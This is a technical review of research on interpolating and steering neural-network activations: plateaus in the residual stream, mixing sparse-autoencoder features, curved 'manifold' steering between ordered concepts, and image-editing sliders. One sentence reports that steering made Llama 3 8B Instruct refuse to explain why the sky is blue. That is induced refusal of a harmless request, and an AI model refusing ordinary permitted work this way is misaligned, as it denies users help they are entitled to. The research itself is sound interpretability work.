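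Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream divides into stable regions, where the output changes little, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region. The evidence for the claim about meaning is weaker. When they sorted pairs of unrelated book excerpts by the steepest slope of r(t), which is 1 for a straight line, pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different tokens. After only one layer, an activation probably still reflects the current token more than the whole passage, so the regions may separate tokens rather than meanings. Token identity can't explain everything, because "mist" and "dust" are different tokens. But only three similar pairs support that point, and the gap between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

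Broader evidence indicates that the jumps sharpen with model size and training. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token excerpts from English books, the median curve was steeper in larger models of both families. OLMo models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the curves steepened during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the plateaus. The steepening levelled off sooner in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 7 billion.

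The jump also doesn't come from a single switch inside the network. Along a typical path in the smallest Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates (units that scale other units up or down) changed sign, while the output seemed to cross only one boundary. Most of these sign changes had little visible effect.

### Which layers make the plateaus

When Janiak and colleagues replaced the activation after the seventh layer of a Qwen2 model instead of the first, the curve was smoother but still jumped near the middle. Experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025 showed the same pattern in more detail. With each additional layer between the replaced activation and the measurement, the curve got flatter at the ends of the path and the jump got sharper, as we would expect if the layers repeatedly corrected errors.

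Each transformer layer contains an attention block and a feedforward block, the second of which processes each position separately. Holding the outputs of the attention blocks constant along the path hardly changed the plateaus, but holding the feedforward outputs constant eliminated them. A version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalization, the step that rescales activations, had almost the same plateaus as the original. These tests used a few example prompts in one model.

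In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved an activation around a circle, which keeps its length constant, and measured how much a later layer's output changed per degree of rotation. Natural activations lay in regions where the output changed slowly, which they call basins, and there was usually a stretch between two natural activations where it changed quickly. They also attribute the effect mainly to feedforward layers.

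They compared these with synthetic activations, made by shuffling the coordinates of natural ones or by drawing random vectors with the same mean and covariance. Synthetic activations also lay in slow regions, but pairs of them generally shared one region, with no fast stretch in between. The height of the barrier separated natural pairs from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Random vectors had seemed to have no plateau in GPT-2 small, but in these models the clearest difference is that natural activations have barriers between them.

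Finlayson and colleagues then looked along a steering direction made by subtracting the average layer-16 activation for English Wikipedia text from the average for Chinese text. Along this direction, the most likely next token was typically English in one slow region and Chinese in the next. If steering works by moving an activation across the barrier between regions, a fixed steering coefficient will move some tokens' activations too far and others not far enough. They therefore chose a separate coefficient for each token to move its activation to the slowest point of the neighbouring region.

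On 10,000 tokens of web text, steering with a tuned fixed coefficient put 74.8% of next tokens in Chinese and 8.2% in another script. Steering guided by the shape of r(t) raised the Chinese share to 77.9% and lowered the other to 6.6%. These gains are modest, but they show that r(t) can guide steering before the experimenter sees any text. Separately, pushing only the first token of a reply into a refusal region made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse to explain why the sky is blue. Nobody has reported the same test with decoder directions.

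### Endpoints built from dictionary features

Giglemiani and colleagues asked whether an activation assembled from dictionary features behaves like a real one. They studied activations after the first layer of GPT-2 small, where their sparse autoencoder had about 21 active features per activation on average. The strongest feature supplied about 49% of the total activation value and the second about 10%.

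Each synthetic activation was a real activation with every active feature replaced by another at the same activation value. In the simplest version, the replacements were random. In the second, each replacement came from the ten features closest to the original in activation frequency. The third version also preserved the angle between the strongest feature and each of the others. After the strongest feature was replaced, each other replacement was chosen so that its cosine similarity to the new strongest feature matched that of the original pair.

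In the first test, Giglemiani and colleagues started from a real activation and moved towards different targets, 1,000 times for each. They recorded where the final-layer activation changed fastest, once in steps of fixed length and once as a fraction t of the path to the target.

| Target of the path | Average length travelled at the fastest change | Average t at the fastest change |
|---|---|---|
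| Another real activation | 20.6 | 0.52 |
| SAE reconstruction of a real activation | 20.7 | 0.53 |
| Features matched for frequency and angle | 21.7 | 0.56 |
| Features matched for frequency | 24.9 | 0.57 |
| Features picked at random | 25.7 | 0.55 |
| Random vector with matching mean and covariance | 26.2 | 0.65 |

Measured by distance travelled, the version that copied the angles was by far the best imitation of a real activation. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the relations between a real activation's features matter, so it isn't just a "bag" of features. However, the targets with matched angles also lay closer to the starting point. When distance is measured as a fraction of the path, the three synthetic versions are almost the same, and the one with randomly picked features imitates real activations slightly better than the other two. This test therefore supports their conclusion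 less than the fixed-length results suggest.

The results for reconstructions are more encouraging for steering with a dictionary. Rebuilding a real activation from its own features hardly moved the point of fastest change. Between real activations, that point fell mostly between t = 0.3 and t = 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so an experimenter who predicted that it would be near the middle would usually have been right.

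The second test checked whether synthetic activations have plateaus. Giglemiani and colleagues started from each kind of activation, moved towards a random vector, and measured how far they could go before the final-layer activation shifted by a set distance. Real activations were the most resistant. Synthetic activations with features matched only for frequency were the least resistant, and those with matched angles were about as resistant as random vectors. SAE reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus, so the synthetic activations were less resistant because of which features were chosen, not because of the SAE's reconstruction error. The researchers suggest that they should also have accounted for which features tend to occur together.

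A natural activation rebuilt from the dictionary therefore makes a good endpoint for interpolation, unlike an invented combination of features. Even when both endpoints are natural, the midpoint is an unusual combination, because mixing two activations with 21 active features each can leave 42 features active at half strength. Steering between two decoder directions is milder because it only adds two features to a natural activation. Heimersheim and Mendel predicted in 2024 that an activation altered by a few features would keep its plateau, but they did not test this. Giglemiani and colleagues replaced every feature at once, and all of their results come from one layer of one small model.

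### Mixing two decoder directions

The nearest thing to a direct two-feature path is the experiment in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated Gemma-2-9B's activations towards mixtures of two dictionary features until a late layer responded. They made each pair of decoder directions orthogonal to each other and to the starting activation, and then described every mixture by an angle φ:

d(φ) = cos φ·d_A + sin φ·d_B

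The experiment rotated the activation at layer 2 from one feature to the other along the spherical linear interpolation (slerp) path, with the angle φ going from 0 to 90 degrees. The response at each φ is the median over 30 five-token prompts.

The rotation needed for a response varied smoothly with φ, and in a typical pair the points lay within 2% of the fitted curve. Someone who knew the two separate thresholds could therefore have estimated the threshold for any mixture in between well. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their findings on stable regions, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. Their main result, that mixtures need a slightly longer push, also held in five other models when they used averaged-activation directions.

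However, the smooth curve shows only how far the internal state moved, and two mixtures can move it equally far towards different text. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published no sample text for the dictionary features; their only sample, about a homeless woman, came from averaged activations. They also chose the features based on how often those features activate, so there was no particular reason to expect an interesting idea between any two of them.

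*PolySAE* (2026) reports the text generated under steering, but only for equal mixtures of two features. PolySAE is a sparse autoencoder whose decoder also has terms for interactions between features. The experimenters added α(d_A + d_B), a scaled sum of the two features' directions, to layer 8 of GPT-2 while it continued 324 neutral prompts. They chose each prompt so that a concept combining the two features would fit. One prompt led up to the name of a controversial cross-border pipeline. Pairs of directions from PolySAE moved the text towards the combined concept far more reliably than pairs from a standard SAE.

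The experimenters also compared each summed direction with a reference direction for the combined concept. The average cosine similarity was 0.31 for the standard SAE and about 20% higher for PolySAE. The sum of two decoder directions therefore only partly matches the direction for the combined concept, and how closely it matches depends on the dictionary. No published experiment appears to have tested what text a model generates at a series of steps between two decoder directions.

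### What the model writes in between

Two informal sets of experiments, both posted on forums, include text generated from mixed activations, and their results seem to disagree. The more recent one used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers. The experimenter recorded layer-40 activations for 207 prompts, sorted them into five clusters, and mixed the activations of five pairs of prompts in eleven steps, generating 30 tokens at each step.

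For one pair, the input stayed "The capital of France is" while the activation moved towards that of a prompt about a cat on a mat. The model wrote the same list of European capitals at every step up to t = 0.5, and the same text about French landmarks at every step from t = 0.6. For another pair, the input was a request for a story about a lighthouse keeper, and the activation moved towards that of the capital prompt. The story stayed the same up to t = 0.4 and had a different keeper at 0.5. The keeper's name was Paris at 0.6 and 0.7, and from 0.8 the story was set at the "Paris Lighthouse".

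Next-word prediction could explain the keeper named Paris more simply than a blend of two ideas. By layer 40, the last activation of "The capital of France is" probably already encodes "Paris" as the next word. In every output where the name appeared, it was the first word the model wrote, and the model then had to continue the story from that word.

The abrupt switches are hard to interpret as well. The experimenter attributes them to gaps between clusters, but one of the two within-cluster pairs also switched, at about t = 0.5, from European capitals to a list that included the Nile. The repeated wording suggests that the model always chose its most likely token. In that case, the text stays the same until a different token becomes the most likely, even if the logits change gradually. The experiment used five pairs and one model and didn't measure the logits, so it can't distinguish a plateau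 from this effect.

The earlier experiments, from 2023, used FLAN-T5, a Google model in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the answer. The experimenter trained small versions to predict how someone would feel in a situation or to list a dish's ingredients, then added c times the encoder activations of a second input to those of the first. The result, h_A + c·h_B, points in the same direction as a mixture at t = c/(1+c) and differs only in length, so c values of 0.1, 1 and 10 correspond to t values of about 0.09, 0.5 and 0.91.

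When the first input was winning a poetry competition and the second was breaking a leg, the answer at c = 0.1 was the same as with no mixing. At c = 1, the answer combined pain and surprise with triumph at overcoming a challenge, and at c = 10 it was mostly pain and shock. An equal mix of tacos and chicken pie produced a list with chicken, tortillas, lettuce and sour cream.

These blends are intelligible, but the tasks made blending easy, since a list of feelings or ingredients can take items from both inputs. Even so, an equal mixture of spinach pasta and beef burritos contained neither pasta nor spinach. The experimenter chose examples by eye, without scoring them, and tried too few values of c to tell a gradual change from a sudden one. The answers were unchanged at c = 0.1, which is consistent with a plateau. The FLAN-T5 and Gemma results may therefore be compatible if a blend appears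 in the middle only when the task has an answer that suits both inputs.

Changes to the input can produce sensible intermediate answers too. Marro and colleagues tested prompts that repeat a word, such as one that lists "apple" four times and asks how many fruits it mentions. As they reduced the weight that attention gave to the repeated word, Llama 3 favoured each number from 4 down to 1 in turn. Over 200 counting tasks, the models gave on average 190% more distinct answers than they would have if the count had stayed fixed. Counting was a favourable case because numbers have a natural order. Still, to improve on this method, a path between features would have to produce intermediate answers that are at least as sensible.

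A plot of r(t) shows where the fast changes occur, but not whether the intermediate answers are sensible. A jump from a list of capitals to a description of landmarks could look the same as a jump from the list to gibberish. A path between two real activations also can't show which feature caused a jump, because dozens of features change together. To attribute the jump to a labelled feature, an experimenter would have to change that feature while holding the others fixed, and compare the result with an equally long path towards an unrelated feature.

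## Tests on ordered concepts: straight paths against curved ones

Tuesday and Wednesday come between Monday and Thursday, so it is easy to tell whether a path from Monday to Thursday produces sensible intermediate answers. If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle, the straight line between Monday and Thursday keeps only 22% of the weekday signal at its midpoint, while the arc along the circle keeps all of it throughout.

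The straight line also turns unevenly. In the table, the circle has a radius of 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and Thursday at 154, and strength is the distance from the centre:

| t | Strength on the line | Angle on the line | Nearest day on the line | Angle on the arc | Nearest day on the arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0° | Monday | 0° | Monday |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 12° | Monday | 39° | Tuesday |
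| 0.4 | 0.30 | 36° | Tuesday | 62° | Tuesday |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 118° | Wednesday | 93° | Wednesday |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 143° | Thursday | 116° | Wednesday |
| 1 | 1.00 | 154° | Thursday | 154° | Thursday |

Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for two-thirds of the arc but only 29% of the line, and the signal on that part of the line never exceeds 0.36. This geometry alone could therefore make the output jump from Monday to Thursday, even without a plateau. Slerp would follow the arc exactly if the circle were centred on zero. In a real model, the loop is only roughly circular and surrounds the average weekday activation, so experimenters fit a curve to the model's activations instead.

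### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They used simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. Their method, manifold steering, works as follows:

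1. Run every question and record the last token's activation at layer 28, along with the probability of each possible answer. All other tokens share one "other" category.
2. Reduce each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most.
3. Average the reduced activations over all questions with the same answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday.
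4. Fit a spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through these averages. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop, and the averages' angles in the plane of the top two components set their order. For letters and ages, the experimenters supply the order.
5. Take 50 points along the curve between two answers, and put each one into the model at the last token of 16 questions.

The fitted curve is their estimate of the activation manifold, the curved surface near which the model's own activations for these concepts lie. For comparison, they took 50 points on the straight line between the same two averages.

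To score a path, they fitted a second curve through the model's average unsteered output for each answer. If p is the steered output and q is the nearest point on this output curve, the distance between them is

D = −ln Σ_i √(p_i·q_i)

The sum measures the overlap between the two sets of probabilities and is 1 when they match. Adding up D over the 50 points gives the path's energy, which is lower when the outputs stay closer to unsteered ones. The last two columns of the table show the energy converted back into a typical overlap per point.

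| Task | Energy, straight | Energy, curved | Overlap, straight | Overlap, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Straight paths had 2.6 to 3 times as much energy as curved ones. The overlaps are a better measure of how much this difference matters. For weekdays and months, even the straight path stayed close to natural outputs on average, though a short stretch in the middle could still have been far from them. For ages, the difference was large throughout.

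The paths differed more visibly in the order in which answers became likely. Probability moved steadily from each answer to the next on curved paths, but on straight paths it jumped between non-adjacent answers, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the midpoint of straight paths, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

The curved path's success is partly to be expected, because the curve passes through average activations such as the one for Tuesday, and putting that average into a late layer should make the model answer "Tuesday". The more informative result is that the outputs between these averages also stay close to natural ones. The comparison with straight steering isn't quite fair, because straight steering replaced the whole activation, while curved steering changed only the 64 reduced components and kept the rest of each question's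 activation. Scoring a straight line within the same 64 components would show how much of the difference comes from the shape of the path.

Distance along the activation curve correlated closely with distance along the output curve, at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. The correlations for straight-line distance were 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. These measurements don't require any steering, so someone who had fitted the activation curve could have estimated beforehand how far a given step would move the output.

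### Working backwards from the output

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, which they call pullback. They chose 20 points along the output curve between two answers and used an optimizer to search for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. They started the search from the straight line between the two averages and did not give the optimizer the shape of the activation curve between them.

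They then compared the path it found with the activation curve, using an R² that is 1 if every point of the path lies on the curve. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 for this path and 0.42 for the straight line. The corresponding values were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages.

This is stronger evidence than the forward test, because the search was not required to end up near the activation curve. For months, letters and ages, however, the researchers added a small penalty on activations much longer or shorter than those at the ends of the path, which tends to make the path bend. They used no penalty for weekdays, so that result is free of this influence. The lower figure for ages suggests that activations some way off the curve can also produce fairly natural outputs.

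### An order learned from the prompt, and a car on a hill

The order can also come from the model's input rather than its training. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid, then gave the model a 2,048-word random walk across the grid. The averaged activations for the 25 words formed a curved sheet. Steering along one direction of the sheet changed a word's row but not its column, and steering along the other did the reverse. Straight paths again jumped between the endpoints.

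"Film" and "rain" have no natural intermediate, so in this experiment the prompt determined what lay between them. The intermediates on a path between two fixed decoder directions might likewise depend on context.

The same researchers trained a small video model on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must build up speed to escape a valley. The model predicts the next image from the last image and the driver's action. In the published example, a curved path between two positions produced images of the car moving smoothly up the hill. On the straight path, the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous, and then it jumped to its final position.

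The images are better evidence than the scores for this model, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated its "output" probabilities from how close an activation was to the activation curve at each position. A path along that curve was therefore bound to score as natural. The example does show that straight-line distance can mislead. The car looks distinctive both at the left wall and at the goal, and the model gives those two positions similar activations although they are at opposite ends of the track. Straight-line distance between activations had a correlation of only 0.06 with distance along the output curve.

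### Beliefs about a number

Some outputs have a meaningful spread, unlike the single right answer to a weekday question. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so the model had in effect estimated its mean and standard deviation.

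The researchers averaged last-layer activations for lists with a mean of 300 and for lists with a mean of 700, all with a standard deviation of 100. When they steered along the straight line between these averages, the output's mean reached 500 as intended, but its spread became much wider. The spread stayed close to 100 when they steered along a spline through the average activations for lists with intermediate means.

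Softmax alone doesn't explain the widening. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, and mixing two parabolas of equal width gives another of the same width:

(1−t)(x−300)² + t(x−700)² = (x − 300 − 400t)² + 160,000·t(1−t)

The last term doesn't depend on x, so it disappears when softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the model's logits followed the bell curve exactly and changed linearly along the path, the mean would move from 300 to 700 with no change in spread. An equal blend of the two sets of probabilities would instead have two peaks and a standard deviation of 224. The spread did widen, so at least one of the two assumptions is false. For example, the model may give distant numbers more probability than a bell curve does.

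A wide output can be natural here, because the unsteered model also produces one when it changes its belief about the mean. In a separate test, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of a list from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The unsteered model's output became much wider after the switch and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The curved path is better for changing the mean while keeping the spread fixed, but it doesn't match how the model moves between the two beliefs.

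Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes, linear classifiers that read a property from an activation, with one for each mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Interpolating between the probe vectors for 300 and 400 gave a good estimate of the vector for 350 without further training. However, a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked only on nearby means. Steering along the single direction from the 300 probe to the 700 probe distorted the spread, while following a path through the whole series of probes kept it steady, but only between about 300 and 500. *Curveball Steering* (2026) similarly reports that different steering vectors work better in different regions of activation space.

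Probe vectors are trained directions, so they resemble decoder directions more than averaged activations do. The results suggest that interpolating between two directions is safest when they represent neighbouring values on one scale.

### What the energy score rewards

The energy score measures how close steered outputs are to unsteered ones, so a curve fitted to unsteered activations has an advantage. A coherent but new intermediate idea would raise the energy and count as a failure. The intermediate averages on each curve came from ordinary prompts that already produce the same answers, so the experiments don't show that steering can do more than changing the input. The language tasks measure only the next token, so they don't test whether a longer text would stay coherent. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal and persuasion among the more abstract concepts that remain to be tested.

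Much of this work comes from overlapping teams at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so a replication by another group is useful. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran the same four tasks without labelled averages or a preset order. They trained an encoder so that distances between encoded activations matched distances between the model's outputs, and used it to find curved paths. The encoder still needed a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays.

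Their paths had lower energy than the baselines by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months, but higher energy for letters and ages. Yet on all four tasks, the probability of the target answer at the end of the path was 1.4 to 5.7 times that of the better baseline, so a path can reach its target reliably and still have high energy.

Oozeer and colleagues are also cautious about whether a smooth surface really exists, and claim only that a curved approximation is useful. Each task consists of a few hundred facts, each worded in about 21 ways, and the resulting activations form clusters.

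### How a dictionary divides up a curve

These experiments used averaged activations, trained probes or a learned encoder. To apply their results to dictionary features, we need to know how a sparse autoencoder represents a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two main possibilities. In capture, a small fixed group of features is active along the whole curve, and their activation values vary to trace its shape. In tiling, each feature is active along only one stretch, and many features together cover the curve.

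Training can favour tiling. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. As the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the autoencoders divided the circle into shorter arcs, because this slightly reduced the total loss. Tiling could use up much of a dictionary. In one simulation, where adding features to a single common curve kept reducing the loss, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million separate concepts.

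However, the autoencoders did not tile the circle when the points also varied in distance from the centre. Distance would vary this way if, as Olah proposes, the length of a direction represents intensity. Michaud and colleagues did not determine which case is closer to real networks.

Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B behave in a way that falls between capture and tiling. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, and tested them on concepts such as temperature, age, colour, weekdays and years. Reconstructions of a curve kept improving as the researchers added features, even after there were well more than enough to span the space the curve occupies. Many features responded most strongly to one stretch of a curve and more weakly on either side, and different features dominated near different weekdays.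 But the features also overlapped and duplicated each other, which the researchers call dilution.

If a feature covers only one stretch of a curve, adding more of its decoder direction pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single features is often ineffective or unreliable, though they don't test the explanation directly.

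### Moving through neighbouring features

An experimenter could approximate the curve by moving in a straight line from each feature to the next. If n features are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of each step is cos(180°/n) from the centre.

| Features on the circle | Strength at the midpoint of each step |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 24 | 0.99 |

When the dictionary has one feature for each day of the week, the strength never falls below 0.90 on a path from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday, but it drops to 0.22 on the direct line. In this ideal case, even a coarse dictionary is enough to avoid most of the loss in strength.

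Bhalla and colleagues found that some dictionary features for calendar years respond to the last digit, activating every ten years, while others carry information about the decade. A step from 1998 to 1999 would change only the last-digit features, but a step from 1999 to 2000 would have to change the decade features too, so there may be no single "next" feature to move to.

The angles between decoder directions are also a poor guide to which features are neighbours. In a test on colours, days and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity failed to group features of the same concept. Statistics on which features tend to activate together or separately grouped them much better. Different dictionaries divided the same curve among different features, although each dictionary's features together represented much the same shape. A list of neighbouring features from one dictionary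 would therefore not carry over to another.

The closest published test steered between average activations instead of dictionary features. Bhalla and colleagues divided each scale into 5 to 10 ranges, averaged the activations in each, and steered in a straight line from each average to the next. For a sentence about the temperature outside, they report that the probabilities of words from "freezing" through "chilly" and "warm" to "burning" changed smoothly and predictably. They don't give a score for smoothness or compare this path with a straight line from one end of the scale to the other, so it is unclear how much the intermediate averages helped.

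Nobody appears to have published the same test with decoder directions. It would mean ordering a family of features by where each responds most strongly, steering through them in that order, and comparing the outputs with those from a straight path of the same strength.

### Curved paths between unrelated features

Most pairs of dictionary features, such as those for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science, don't belong to one scale. They have no ordered concepts between them, as Tuesday and Wednesday lie between Monday and Thursday, so there is no obvious curve to fit. A straight path may be enough for these pairs. The weekday signal nearly vanishes on the straight path because Monday and Thursday point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.90. Two unrelated features are more likely to be nearly perpendicular, and the midpoint between perpendicular features keeps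 a strength of 0.71.

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, one from the curve or surface of each concept present. In this model, an ordinary feature with a single direction is a ray. If the bridge and brain science are both rays, any mixture of them is a possible activation, because a text can be about both. A straight path between them therefore stays within the set of possible activations. A straight path between weekdays leaves that set, because the points inside the circle don't correspond to any day. The model doesn't guarantee good output, because it doesn't describe how later layers will handle a combination that rarely occurs in text, or one at ten times its natural strength.

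An experimenter can still build a curved path between unrelated endpoints by going through real examples. Xu and colleagues had no preset order for their roughly 2,000 characters, so they linked each character's averaged activation to its nearest neighbours, found the shortest route through the links, and smoothed it. In Llama 3.1 8B, distance along these routes predicted which of two characters behaved more like a third with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distance and 50% for guessing. Steering along the routes gave more coherent intermediate characters than straight steering, mainly where the route was furthest from the straight line.

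A similar route from the bridge to brain science would pass through activations from real texts, perhaps about cables and then about nerves. The ideas along the route would depend on which texts the experimenter had collected. But the experimenter could list those texts before steering, and use them to predict specifically what the model should write at each step.

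## Image and text-embedding models: interpolations that can be seen or read

Pixels, unlike words, can take intermediate values, so a picture can show a gradual change that would be hidden in a sentence. Many image networks also represent a whole picture with a single vector, called its embedding, and a generator can turn an altered embedding back into a picture. A few text models do the same for sentences. An experimenter can then inspect the output at every step of an interpolation path. With pictures, the experimenter can also compare these outputs with a direct blend of the pixels, which serves as a true input-space baseline.

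### Cross-fades and morphs

Gradually blending the pixels of two images produces a cross-fade, in which both images are faintly visible at once unless their shapes line up. Interpolating in a network's internal space can reshape or move objects instead, but only if it is done deep enough in the network.

*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) mixed the activations of two images in an image-recognition network, then used a second network to rebuild a picture from each mixture. Mixing at the fifth convolutional layer simply overlaid the two images, while mixing at the next layer gave a smooth morph from one to the other. The convolutional layer keeps a rough map of where things are in the picture, which probably explains the overlay.

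Generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a second network that classifies images as real or generated, made such morphs a common demonstration. Diffusion autoencoders later produced them with generators that build an image by removing noise. *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks* (2017), which trained a generator without the second network, showed internal paths between faces and between bedrooms next to pixel blends of the same images. The paths and blends differed most clearly in the middle. *Autoencoder Image Interpolation by Shaping the Latent Space* (2020) also reported more realistic images from internal paths than from pixel blends, but warned that a straight path can leave the region where the training images lie and produce unpredictable images.

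These comparisons relied on looking at examples, and their endpoints were whole images. The same is true of the cherry-banana hybrid in *Language-Informed Visual Concept Learning* (2023), which applied slerp in 12 steps to embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Connecting such morphs to dictionary features requires experiments that change named features.

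### Strengthening one feature

Most work with SAEs on images strengthens or weakens one feature or a small group of features. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* trained an SAE on 1.4 million CLIP image embeddings and found features for golden retrievers, image borders and the presence of two of something. Editing these features changed the generated picture while keeping it coherent, and several edits could be applied together.

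In a follow-up experiment, the effect of smoothly lowering a feature's activation values depended on the feature. Lowering the values for fog features thinned the fog, but lowering those for an animal made the animal smaller until it disappeared. A pixel cross-fade to an empty scene would have made the animal transparent instead.

Steering harder doesn't always produce more of the concept. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added single decoder directions to the activations of diffusion transformers, which turn noise into a picture guided by a prompt. They applied the push only to the part of the picture containing the target object, such as a dress they wanted to turn red. In one example, doubling the push from 15% to 30% of the typical activation length brought the dress no closer to the request but nearly doubled the change in the rest of the picture.

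Over 1,000 edits, one well-chosen feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a direction built from the desired picture's own activations. That figure uses the best of several strengths tried for each edit, so it doesn't measure how well anyone could have chosen the strength in advance.

### SAEdit and the smoothness of a slider

An experimenter can also steer the encoded text that guides the generator. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) did this using SAE features in a text encoder, and Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to build a slider in *SAEdit*. Their SAE has 65,536 features and works on the embeddings that T5, a Google text encoder, produces for each word or word piece of a prompt.

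To make a "laughing" slider, they compared the sparse codes of prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing" and kept the features whose values rose most. They repeated this for 100 pairs and extracted the direction v that the results had most in common. They then edited only the embedding e of the word "woman":

e' = decode(f(e) + ω·v)

Here f(e) is the word's sparse code and ω is the strength of the edit. Because an SAE's decoder is linear, raising ω moves the embedding along a straight line, whose direction depends on the SAE. While the generator makes a picture, ω starts near zero and grows exponentially as the generator removes noise, up to a cap. A higher slider setting makes ω grow faster. Equal steps of the slider therefore don't move the embedding by equal distances, so an uneven change in the face could come from this schedule as well as from the generator.

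Kamenetsky and colleagues tested 432 edits of pictures of people, each at three to five strengths. In 390 pairwise judgments, people preferred SAEdit overall 70% to 93% of the time, depending on the competing method. The comparison did not include plain interpolation between the text embeddings of the two prompts, but they show two examples in which it either changed the image too little or altered other parts of the scene.

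Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, tested something close to the missing baseline. They steered with the average difference between the embeddings of paired prompts, such as "smiling" and "neutral", without an SAE. To measure smoothness, they made six pictures at evenly spaced strengths. For each of the five steps between them, they calculated p_i, the step's share of the total change in how well the picture matched the requested edit, and q_i, its share of the total visible change. Their score is

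MID = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

where lower is better.

| Method, all with the same image generator | Success of the edit (higher is better) | MID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SAEdit | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Averaged direction, added to relevant words | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Averaged direction, added to the first token only | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Averaged direction, added to every token | 0.44 | 0.51 |

SAEdit was slightly smoother than the averaged direction but had half the effect. Ekin and Gandelsman attribute much of SAEdit's smoothness to edits that barely change the picture. The first-token result supports this explanation, because steering that token had almost no effect yet scored as well on smoothness as SAEdit. The first token usually contains little information about the concept. However, Ekin and Gandelsman were testing a competitor to their own method, and they included changes of style and of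 whole scenes, while the SAEdit tests had concentrated on people.

MID also can't detect a sudden switch. If the whole edit happened in one of the five steps, that step would have all of the visible change and all of the change in meaning, so the two sets of shares would match and MID would be 0, its best score.

A slider can look smooth because of how its steering coefficients are spaced. Ekin and Gandelsman's method generates about 14 pictures per edit and adjusts the coefficients until neighbouring pictures look about equally different. This suits a user who wants an even slider, but it can hide a range of coefficients where the picture barely changes. To see how the network responds, an experimenter has to plot the change in the picture against the coefficients.

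### Exchanging one set of features for another

Strengthening a smile leaves the rest of the face in place, but turning a pig into a bunny means weakening one set of features while strengthening another. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, made the pig-to-bunny change in SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that needs one to four steps to make a picture. They trained a separate SAE with 5,120 features on each of four blocks, using the update that the block adds to the residual stream.

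Researchers generated two pictures from the same random noise with nearly identical prompts, one for a cute pig and one for a cute bunny. Software marked the animal in each. They then ran one prompt again, subtracting some of that animal's features and adding some of the other's inside the marked region. The new picture had visible traits of both animals.

For 296 such pairs in nine categories, they measured how far the picture differed from the original and how well it matched the other prompt. At a given distance from the original, transferring SAE features gave a better match than transferring neurons or whole activations in every category except deleting an object. Adding more features at full strength gave a result close to that of transferring the whole activation, as expected if the features together rebuild that activation.

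Surkov and colleagues write that changing the number and strength of the transferred features should ideally allow smooth interpolation, but they didn't measure whether successive images changed smoothly. Their largest transfers involved 160 features, which is closer to mixing two whole sparse codes than to moving between two features.

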